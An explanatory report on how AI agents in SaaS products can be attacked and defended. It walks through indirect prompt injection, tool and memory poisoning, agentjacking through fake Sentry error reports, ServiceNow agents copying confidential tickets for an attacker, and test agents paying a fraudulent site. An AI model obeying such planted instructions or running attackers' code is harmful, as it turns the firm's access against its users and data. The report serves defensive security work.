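# Attack surfaces of SaaS AI agents: input sanitization, tool allowlists and sandboxed execution

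## What a SaaS agent is and why outside text can steer it

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a business rents and uses over the internet instead of running it on its own machines. Many firms keep their customer records, support tickets, email and shared documents in such services, and vendors have been adding AI agents to them. A SaaS agent is an AI system inside one of these services that reads the firm's data and can use tools to look up records, send messages or run code. Much of what it reads comes from outside the firm, since anyone who can fill in a web form or send an email can put text in front of the model. Current language models cannot reliably tell a stranger's text from the instructions of the people who deployed them.

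### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He settled on this definition after crowdsourcing 211 of them on Twitter.

A hypothetical office furniture firm has a public form on its website where anyone can ask about prices. Each entry goes into the firm's customer database as a "lead", meaning a possible customer. A sales agent reads the new leads, checks the customer records to see whether the firm already deals with the company asking, and drafts a reply for a salesperson. It can also run short scripts to work out a quote. Products like this exist. The trade site Salesforce Ben lists a "Lead Nurturing Agent" among the ready-made sales agents on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities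 in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that researchers had extracted customer data from Agentforce through a public lead form like this one.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sales agent has different tools but would run in much the same way:

1. A request arrives. A salesperson asks for replies to the morning's leads, or a new lead sets the agent off automatically.
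2. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt. The prompt holds standing instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, the request itself and any data the harness has already fetched. All the text the model has to work from at a given moment is its context.
3. The model generates text. This is either a finished message or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments (the records tool, say, with a company's name).
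4. The harness carries out the tool call and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle of call and result repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

The model reaches the database only by writing a text request that ordinary software carries out, so the firm can refuse the request before it runs. Text mostly accumulates in the context. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which saves computation, and the harness condenses the conversation only when it grows too long. The stranger's words from the web form are therefore still in the context when the model chooses which records to query, writes a script and drafts the reply. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

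The firm's own rules reach the model by the same route. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* to Agentforce describes a "Reasoning Engine" made of prompts, code and model calls. Administrators adjust it through subagents, instructions and actions, which the guide describes as a way of engineering the prompts. A rule that an administrator writes on a settings page may therefore become a few more sentences in the context, next to the lead.

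### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and attributed the problem to developers building products by joining their own instructions and a user's text into a single string. Within days, a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work was posting whatever other users told it to.

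In these early cases of direct prompt injection, the attacker was the person typing to the model, and the damage was mostly embarrassment or a leaked prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never touches the system plants instructions in content that the agent will read later, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. When Bing Chat was open in the browser's sidebar, text on a web page could affect the model even if the user could not see that text. They compared reading retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, and they warned about future assistants that could read emails, look up personal data and send messages, which is very nearly what the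 sales agent can do.

The difference matters because it affects whose access the attacker uses. Someone who injects instructions directly usually works through their own account. The stranger who fills in the furniture firm's form has no account, but gains some use of the firm's if the attack works.

Both kinds of prompt injection differ from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker has forbidden. Willison has complained that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

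### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, one of the oldest weaknesses of websites. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in a visitor's input, the visitor can write input that runs as a command. Parameterized queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, such as `select * from customers where name = ?`, and passes the input separately. The database then compares the input with the stored names and never runs it as a command.

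In 2022 Willison hoped for a language-model equivalent of SQL's parameterized queries, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injection through the input field still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought a parameterized prompt would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture.

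Outside text can steer an agent because the model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. A harness such as Codex sends a structured request in which every item has a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. The server then turns the request into a single prompt, and the prompt into tokens. Bolin describes the role as an indication of how much weight the content should have, which is weaker than a rule enforced by a parser. A model can learn to favour the developer's text over the user's, and usually will, but no separate mechanism stops it from acting on lower-priority text.

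In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its version of the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He writes that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". It is therefore very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterized queries mitigate SQL injection. Developers can screen for attacks, train models to prefer instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain one. The history of SQL injection gives the warning some weight. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but websites adopted SQL without defending against it. Attacks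 peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches.

This argument is about guarantees, not about how often attacks on a well-trained model succeed. A model could become very hard to fool and still have no firm boundary. But a low failure rate protects less against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can easily submit a public form again. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that commercial filters advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Suppose each submission of the furniture firm's form had an independent 5% chance of getting through. The attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in fourteen submissions, and about a 92% chance in fifty. Real attempts are not independent, and a firm that logs failed tool calls, as David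 C recommends, may notice someone practising.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes that designers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they aren't authorized to do themselves. The term goes back to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

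Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and a user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there even though the user did not, so it overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler got its authority from both its operators and its user, and had no way to keep the two apart. Checking file names would not work, since the list of sensitive files would keep changing. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user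 would not have had one for the billing file.

Like the compiler, the sales agent works on text from someone who lacks the authority it holds, in this case the firm's right to query customer records. A programmer could fix the compiler because separate parts of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, and each could be tied to the proper authority. A model, however, generates a tool call from its whole context, and nothing in the call records whether the salesperson's request or the stranger's text prompted it.

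David C concludes that designers should focus on limiting what the agent can do, using safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. They should assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has. If the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the sales agent could not access customer records while a stranger's lead is in its context. The rule is sound, but it would stop the agent from comparing leads with records, which is the product's whole purpose.

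### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Under Willison's less drastic test, an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an outsider could have written or altered) and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then have the agent fetch the data and send it out, which is called exfiltration. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack, Anthropic and others, and says that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Blocking every route is difficult because a tool that can make any web request, even to load an image, can send data with it.

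The test covers only theft, but an agent with no outside connection could still delete records or change a price on a stranger's instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and uses wider categories. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), or it can change state or communicate externally (C). If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

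Meta works through the options for an email assistant. The sales agent has all three properties as designed, and the same reasoning gives the furniture firm these choices:

| Property the firm gives up | Change to the sales agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy inputs | Reads leads only from senders the firm already trusts | New prospects, the reason for having a public form, get no help from the agent |
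| B: sensitive systems and private data | Drafts replies without access to customer records | Replies ignore existing contracts and past orders |
| C: changing state or communicating externally | Cannot send, alter records or contact outside addresses without a person's approval | Staff must review each action |

Most firms would presumably choose the last option. Meta warns that a user may approve a request blindly, and that the rule supplements the older principle of giving a program no more access than it needs. The rule also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. The sales agent could research a prospect on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the customer records. Planted text might still be in the context, but it could not cause the records to be sent out. Meta gives no test results for the rule. The argument for it is that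 it does not depend on the model behaving well, provided the firm has correctly judged what counts as sensitive and what counts as a way to send data out.

### Where the controls sit in the loop

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant on two agent frameworks and ran the same attacks on both. Most of the weaknesses came from the design and the tools and had little to do with the framework. Unit 42 recommends defences at different points of the loop and considers no single one sufficient.

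In the sales agent, ingress sanitization would happen before the lead's text enters the context. It covers cleaning the text, marking it as outside material and screening it for planted instructions. It must be repeated for every tool result, because each one brings in new text. For example, a customer record may contain a note that an outsider wrote months ago.

Limits on tools should apply after the model makes a tool call and before the harness carries it out. The harness can compare the call with an allowlist (a list of permitted tools, arguments or destinations) and refuse everything else. The firm might let the agent query records only for the company named in the lead, and let it draft messages but not send them. The check works the same way whether the salesperson or the stranger prompted the call.

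Execution limits apply while a tool runs code. The script that calculates a quote needs the price list but not network access, so it can run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach. A sandbox covers only what runs inside it. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox applies to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, must enforce their own limits. Likewise, a sandbox around the furniture firm's quoting script would not restrict the firm's records tool.

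None of these checks apply to the finished draft, because it is a message rather than a tool call. If the salesperson's app loads an image from a web address in the draft, the request can carry data out of the firm before anyone presses send.

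## Where untrusted content and stolen access enter

The furniture firm's web form is one of many places where an outsider can leave text for an agent. The risk at each place depends on who can write there, when the agent reads the text, and whose permissions the agent has then. The table shows what is typical for each, though products differ.

| Entry point | Who can write there | When the agent reads it | Whose permissions it then uses |
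|---|---|---|---|
| Public forms and tickets | Anyone, or any customer with an account | When an entry arrives or an employee asks about it | The agent's own account, or the employee's |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | When it sorts, summarizes or answers the inbox | The inbox owner's |
| Shared documents | Anyone who can edit or comment | When a question or search brings up the document | Those of the employee who asked |
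| Web pages | The page's owner, and often its commenters | When it searches or browses | Those of the user who set the task |
| Tool results | Anyone who can put data into the connected service | After each tool call | Those of the user who set the task |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | When a session starts, before any tool call | All those the agent has in that session |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent once saved | In later sessions | Those of whoever is using the agent by then |
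| Browser extensions | The maker of another extension in the same browser | When that extension triggers the agent | Those of every account signed in to the browser |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who can influence the other agent | When the other agent hands over a task | Often those of the user who started the conversation |

In nearly every row, the person who wrote the text has fewer access rights than the person the agent is reading it for.

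### Forms, tickets, email and documents

An attacker can fill in a form for free, and the attack may begin days later, when an employee with wide access asks the agent to deal with the entry. Strangers can also submit text through public chat windows. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Rein Security found a series of weaknesses in a major retailer's assistant that could let attackers get past its security controls.

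Anyone who has a person's email address can send them a message, and an agent that summarizes their inbox will read it whether or not they open it. This makes zero-click attacks possible, which require no click or approval from the victim. Researchers have demonstrated one against Microsoft 365. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also mentions a test that tricked an AI email agent into leaking keys to Amazon's cloud service.

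Shared documents can contain untrusted content even though somebody at the firm chose whom to invite. The people invited often include customers and contractors, and an agent may read their comments along with the text. One built-in task of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, opens the user's latest Google Doc and its comments, according to The Hacker News (2026). Also, once a salesperson saves a supplier's brochure to the furniture firm's shared drive, the agent can no longer tell from the file's location that an outsider wrote it.

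### Web pages

An agent that browses the web reads pages from owners the firm doesn't know. Attackers often leave their instructions on these pages visible, although hidden text, like the kind that worked on Bing Chat, gets most of the attention. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) reports that visible plain text was the most common method in the company's monitoring data, at 37.8%, while text hidden by page styling accounted for 16.9%. A filter that removed only hidden text would therefore miss the largest group.

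### Tool results and tool descriptions

A connected tool may pass on text that a stranger wrote. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from running software to help developers find faults. A website that sends these reports has a key in its code that any visitor can read. Sentry describes the key as safe to publish because it only lets people submit data.

In *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, Tenet Security (2026) named an attack through this route "agentjacking". The attacker submits a false error report containing instructions formatted like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through MCP, mistakes the instructions for Sentry's guidance and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The attacker can then reach cloud keys, access tokens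 and the addresses of private code. The attack works because Sentry accepts text from anyone and the agent trusts what Sentry returns.

Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, The Next Web reported. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also counted 2,388 exposed organizations, meaning those with usable public keys, but their developers may not have connected an agent to Sentry.

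Accounts differ on how far the tests went. Tenet Security says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing", but also that it confirmed execution at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, refers to over 100 real-world targets. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* makes the strongest claim, that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. If that is right, the tests reached working systems outside a laboratory. But the code was the researchers' own, and none of these accounts describes a theft by criminals.

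Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry declined to fix the root cause, called the problem "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. Sentry has a point, since error reports have to carry unpredictable text from failed programs. Tenet, which sells security for agents, argues that the attack can now be stopped only when the agent decides to act. Muncaster reports that Tenet advises firms to ask which tools their agents connect to, whether those tools return untrusted data, and what prevents that data from triggering code execution.

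Tool descriptions give an outsider an earlier opening because they are in the prompt from the start. When a tool comes from an outside MCP server, whoever runs that server writes the description. Instructions planted there can work even if the agent never calls the tool, and they can affect how it uses other tools. This attack is usually called tool poisoning. Suppose the furniture firm adds a third-party tool that calculates delivery times. The tool has no access to customer records, but its description sits in the same context as the description of the records tool. The operator can change the description after the firm approves the tool, so a one-time review is not enough unless the firm also blocks or rechecks every change.

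### Stored memory

Some agents save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a customer's history, and load them into later prompts. In memory poisoning, planted text gets the agent to save a false note or a standing instruction, which stays in memory even after the email or web page that carried the text is gone. Someone who investigates a strange payment in June may find nothing suspicious in that day's log, because the agent read the planted text in March. If several employees share the memory, one person's session can also affect another's.

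Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts poisoned memory among four findings by four research teams within about ten days of July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler the same month, warns of a related problem, in which an agent that mistakes a fraudulent site for a real one may carry the false information into the documents it consults for later answers. Zscaler tested only the first step, whether a model misjudged the site.

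### Other browser extensions

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that works where the user is already signed in to email, documents and business services. Other extensions run in the same browser, and some can run scripts on the same pages.

In late April 2026, the security company LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script on claude.ai, Anthropic's site, including scripts that other extensions had injected. Claude for Chrome checked which site a command came from but not which program sent it. LayerX showed that an extension with no permissions could send the agent arbitrary prompts and make it act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and described it as a confused-deputy problem.

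Anthropic responded in May with an allowlist that limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's mail, latest document or calendar. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the allowlist changed what could be requested but not who could request it. Manifold Security found that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks by imitating the user's click, because Claude for Chrome does not check whether a person or a script made the click.

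Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity under the default setting, which requires the user to approve the task before the agent reads anything. The rating rises to 9.6 for users who have switched on "Act without asking", which removes that prompt. A second weakness is that the agent's side panel can take its permission setting from the address that opens it, and one value turns off all the checks, including the approval step. Only the extension can build that address at present, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit this weakness.

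Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the first, and that the extension uses the second setting only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found both weaknesses still there. No patch was available as of 14 July. Manifold proposed two small fixes: rejecting clicks that a script generates, and always opening the panel in the mode that asks first.

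The attacker in this case writes nothing for the model to read. Anthropic wrote the nine prompts, so a filter for suspicious text would find nothing wrong with them.

### Messages from other agents

ServiceNow is an online service that large organizations use for IT support and other internal requests. When one of its Now Assist agents cannot finish a task alone, an orchestrator looks for another agent on the same team that can. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, which sells security for online services, found that planted instructions could exploit these handoffs. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

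Costello created an account that could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to file a ticket with instructions in the description field. An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the ticket. That agent could not carry out the planted instructions, so the system brought in a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own, where his account could read them. The agents had the administrator's rights because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the conversation. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give an account the administrator role and to send data out by email.

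ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Three defaults made the attack possible:

- The language models that ServiceNow offered for these conversations supported the search for other agents.
- ServiceNow put agents on the same team when a customer deployed them to the same chat channel.
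- It made each published agent visible to the others on its team.

Costello recommends that a person approve each action by any tool that changes records or sends email, and that firms put powerful agents on separate teams from those that read outsiders' text. He also recommends a monitoring product from AppOmni, his employer. Separate teams would have stopped the ticket attack, because the categorizing agent could not have found another agent to do the copying. But separation also removes part of the reason for having agents cooperate. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

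### What is specific to SaaS

ServiceNow's customers run largely the same software, with the same defaults and ready-made agents, so one mistake can create a weakness at thousands of firms. In October 2025 Costello reported a second problem to ServiceNow, and AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. Certain connections for outside agents came with the same secret in every customer's installation. Anyone who knew the secret could impersonate an employee by giving that employee's email address, because the system required no further proof, and could then run AI agents with the employee's rights. Costello showed that an outsider with no account could create a new administrator by using an example agent that ServiceNow had supplied to every customer.

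In this attack, the impostor gives the agent orders directly, without planting text. The shared platform also let ServiceNow fix its hosted service quickly, on 30 October, a week after the report. ServiceNow later removed the example agent. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a Spanish public vulnerability database, also dates the hosted fix to October 2025. Nobody had seen attackers use the flaw when it became public in January 2026, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*.

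BodySnatcher also showed that an experimental agent that an employee built but never released could still help an attacker. Costello found that any active agent would run if the caller had the right permissions, even if it had never been deployed to a chat channel. Most people had assumed that an agent had to be deployed this way before anyone could use it outside testing. AppOmni recommends that firms approve agents before activation and shut down unused ones.

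Such advice is hard to follow when staff can build an agent from a settings page without writing code. The employee who builds it may not know which defaults apply, and Costello notes that administrators often don't realize their agents share a team. The building tools are also a target. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported that a single phishing link could have let attackers create malicious agents inside a company's workspace.

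SaaS is also distinctive for its standing connections between services. When the furniture firm links its sales agent to its email and customer database, each service issues a token, a credential that lets the agent's vendor access that service without anyone's password. The vendor stores the tokens so that the agent can work at any hour. Anyone who steals them can use the agent's access directly, without going through the agent.

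### Salesloft Drift: a theft without any injection

This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to turn visitors' conversations into Salesforce leads. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's client alert, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

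From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's investigators found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself. The requests carried valid tokens for an application that the customers had approved. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan attributed the scale to a single token stolen from Salesloft, which gave access to the tokens of any organization that had connected Drift. The attackers automated the copying, then searched the data for keys and passwords to other systems.

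Krebs on Security (2025) recounted how the warnings to customers widened in stages. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not disclose the token theft. Google described the theft on 26 August. Two days later it added that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and that the stolen tokens covered other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as potentially compromised. Salesforce cut off Drift the same day.

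The attack did not involve Drift's language model. The attackers could have done the same with tokens stolen from a plain contact form, and sanitizing visitors' messages would not have stopped them. The damage depended on how many tokens Salesloft held, what each one allowed, and how soon customers revoked them.

### What attackers have done so far

Apart from the Drift theft, these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Evidence of how criminals use planted instructions comes mostly from the public web, because anyone can scan it.

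The broadest search is Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. It first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, then had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and finally had people review the results. Matching phrases would not have been enough, because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. Most of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, instructions for summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on the reader's computer. These looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

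The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no page counts for either month, so the growth could have started from a very small base. The search would also have missed unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. That last gap is serious for SaaS agents, because the tickets, inboxes and customer records they read are all behind a login.

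Unit 42 used its own monitoring data and published twelve cases in detail. Its summary is more alarming than Google's and says criminals are "actively" weaponizing these attacks, but its figures are compatible with Google's. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Destroying data accounted for 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation for 9.5%. These figures describe what the pages' creators intended and don't measure how often they succeeded. The most elaborate case was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses", which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. Its page contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advertising checker in actual use.

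Zscaler followed two campaigns in July 2026 and tested whether they could work. In one, an attacker built a fake documentation page for a Python software library and pushed it up the search results. In hidden text on the page, the attacker told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler found ten code repositories by the same attacker that linked to similar sites. In the other campaign, a copy of the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the real site.

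Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 language models. Four of them made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the fake DeBank site, the models only had to say which addresses to trust. No model accepted the fake site when it could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the fake page alone. These counts of models don't measure how often a given model would fail over repeated attempts.

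Zscaler did not confirm that any real agent had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never in the small amount the site requested, SC Media reported. Those payments may have come from earlier frauds. Card payments would not have shown up in the wallet. Even a matching sum would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen low prices to stay within the spending limits that firms typically set for agents.

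The three studies found many attempts, a few of them clearly criminal, but no confirmed loss. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents with more access are worth more to attackers and automation lets them make each attempt with fewer resources. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives some early sign of this, reporting in August that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions aimed at AI agents.

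## Cleaning, marking and screening content before the model reads it

The furniture firm can first try to stop a planted instruction before the lead enters the sales agent's context. This ingress sanitization has four possible steps, ranging from fixed rules that take little compute to a model that rewrites what the agent will see. A firm can use any of them alone or run them in sequence.

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | Typical failure |
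|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A raw email, page, form entry or file | Software deletes hidden text, invisible characters, markup and metadata | Roughly the text a person would see | Instructions in plain sight pass through |
| Marking | Outside text | Software adds symbols to the text or encodes it, and the standing instructions explain the marks | The same text, labelled as outside material | The model follows the text anyway |
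| Screening | A whole message or tool result | A classifier scores it for signs of an attack | A decision to pass, hold or block it | Reworded attacks pass, and harmless messages don't |
| Extraction or deletion | A tool result, often with the task | A model copies out the needed data or deletes passages that look like instructions | A shorter text | False facts survive, and useful information disappears |

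### Fixed rules

An email or web page often contains text that its reader never sees. Page styling can hide words, some Unicode characters display nothing, and files carry comments, image descriptions and author fields. A cleaning program can parse the file, keep only what a browser would display, delete every character on a fixed list and pass on plain text. The program is fast and treats the same input the same way each time, so a firm can guarantee that the listed characters never reach the model, whereas the later steps offer no such guarantee.

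The rules also delete some legitimate content. Marketing emails often include a hidden line that mail programs show as a preview. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, so deleting them all would garble some customers' messages. In a support ticket, the image description may be the only text that explains a screenshot.

A more serious limit is that these rules address how text is hidden but not what instructions it contains. Unit 42 found that many attackers don't hide their instructions. A stranger who fills in the furniture firm's form has little reason to hide them if the agent reads the entry before any employee does. Cleaning still means that an employee who checks a suspicious lead sees the same words as the model.

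### Marking text as outside material

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a family of marking methods called spotlighting, and describe three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the standing instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the outside text.
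- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special symbol, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as Base64, which capable models can read without a separate decoder.

For datamarking, they suggest a Unicode character that ordinary text should never contain. The cleaning program can delete that character from incoming text, so an attacker can't imitate the mark.

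The test of spotlighting used 1,000 generated documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. The attack success rate was the share of cases in which the planted instruction achieved its goal. With no defence, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was roughly 50% to 60%. A warning in the standing instructions made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarizing the document and 8% for answering questions about it. Encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8% on the same tasks. Datamarking did not harm performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks but had little effect on GPT-4.

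These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and the attack was crude. Hines and colleagues had described the mark as a continuous signal of where the text came from, but Google's researchers later questioned that explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that triggered the model. If so, the mark disrupts particular wordings and does not give the model a general sense of which text to distrust. Google's researchers therefore expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

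### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier scores a message or tool result, and the harness blocks or holds anything above a threshold. Most injection classifiers are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) argues that these classifiers learn the patterns in their training data and do worse on unfamiliar prompts.

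They can also be very disruptive. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, in which researchers can plant instructions in tool results. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a publicly available classifier from Protect AI on the harmless versions of these tasks with three models. The classifier wrongly intervened in 61% to 65% of the tasks. With GPT-4o, it reduced average attack success from 26% to 10%, but the agent completed only 41% of the harmless tasks, down from 78% without the classifier. The rate of wrong interventions will usually be higher per task than per message, because an agent may read several tool results in one task and one wrongly blocked result can be enough to ruin it.

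Salesforce announced a more specialized product, A2X Guard, on 3 December 2026. It checks the messages that outside AI agents, such as a customer's personal assistant, send to a business's own systems. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) explains that it reads each message together with the conversation so far and the firm's written policies. It scores 17 kinds of risk in a single pass, then passes the message, holds it for a person or blocks it, depending on thresholds the firm sets. Its targets include an assistant that relays an instruction planted in an email as the customer's own request, and a series of requests that each look harmless but together break a policy. If the firm changes its refund limit, it can edit the policy text without retraining the model.

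Salesforce tested A2X Guard on 391 conversations containing 5,212 messages. A2X Guard caught 75% of the policy violations and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model given the same rules, caught 79% of violations but wrongly flagged about 33% of harmless messages. A2X Guard was more than ten times as fast, taking at most 68 milliseconds per message. The 75% covers violations of every kind, including requests for data outside a customer's permissions, so it doesn't measure how often A2X Guard catches planted instructions specifically. A false-alarm rate of 2.3% is low for this kind of product, but the conversations averaged 13 messages. If false alarms were independent, about a quarter of harmless conversations of that length would trigger at least one.

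False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose a vendor screens 100,000 records, of which 10 contain planted instructions, with a classifier that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless records. These numbers are only illustrative. On average the result would be:

| | Malicious records | Harmless records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | About 1,000 |
| Passed | 0.5 | About 98,990 |

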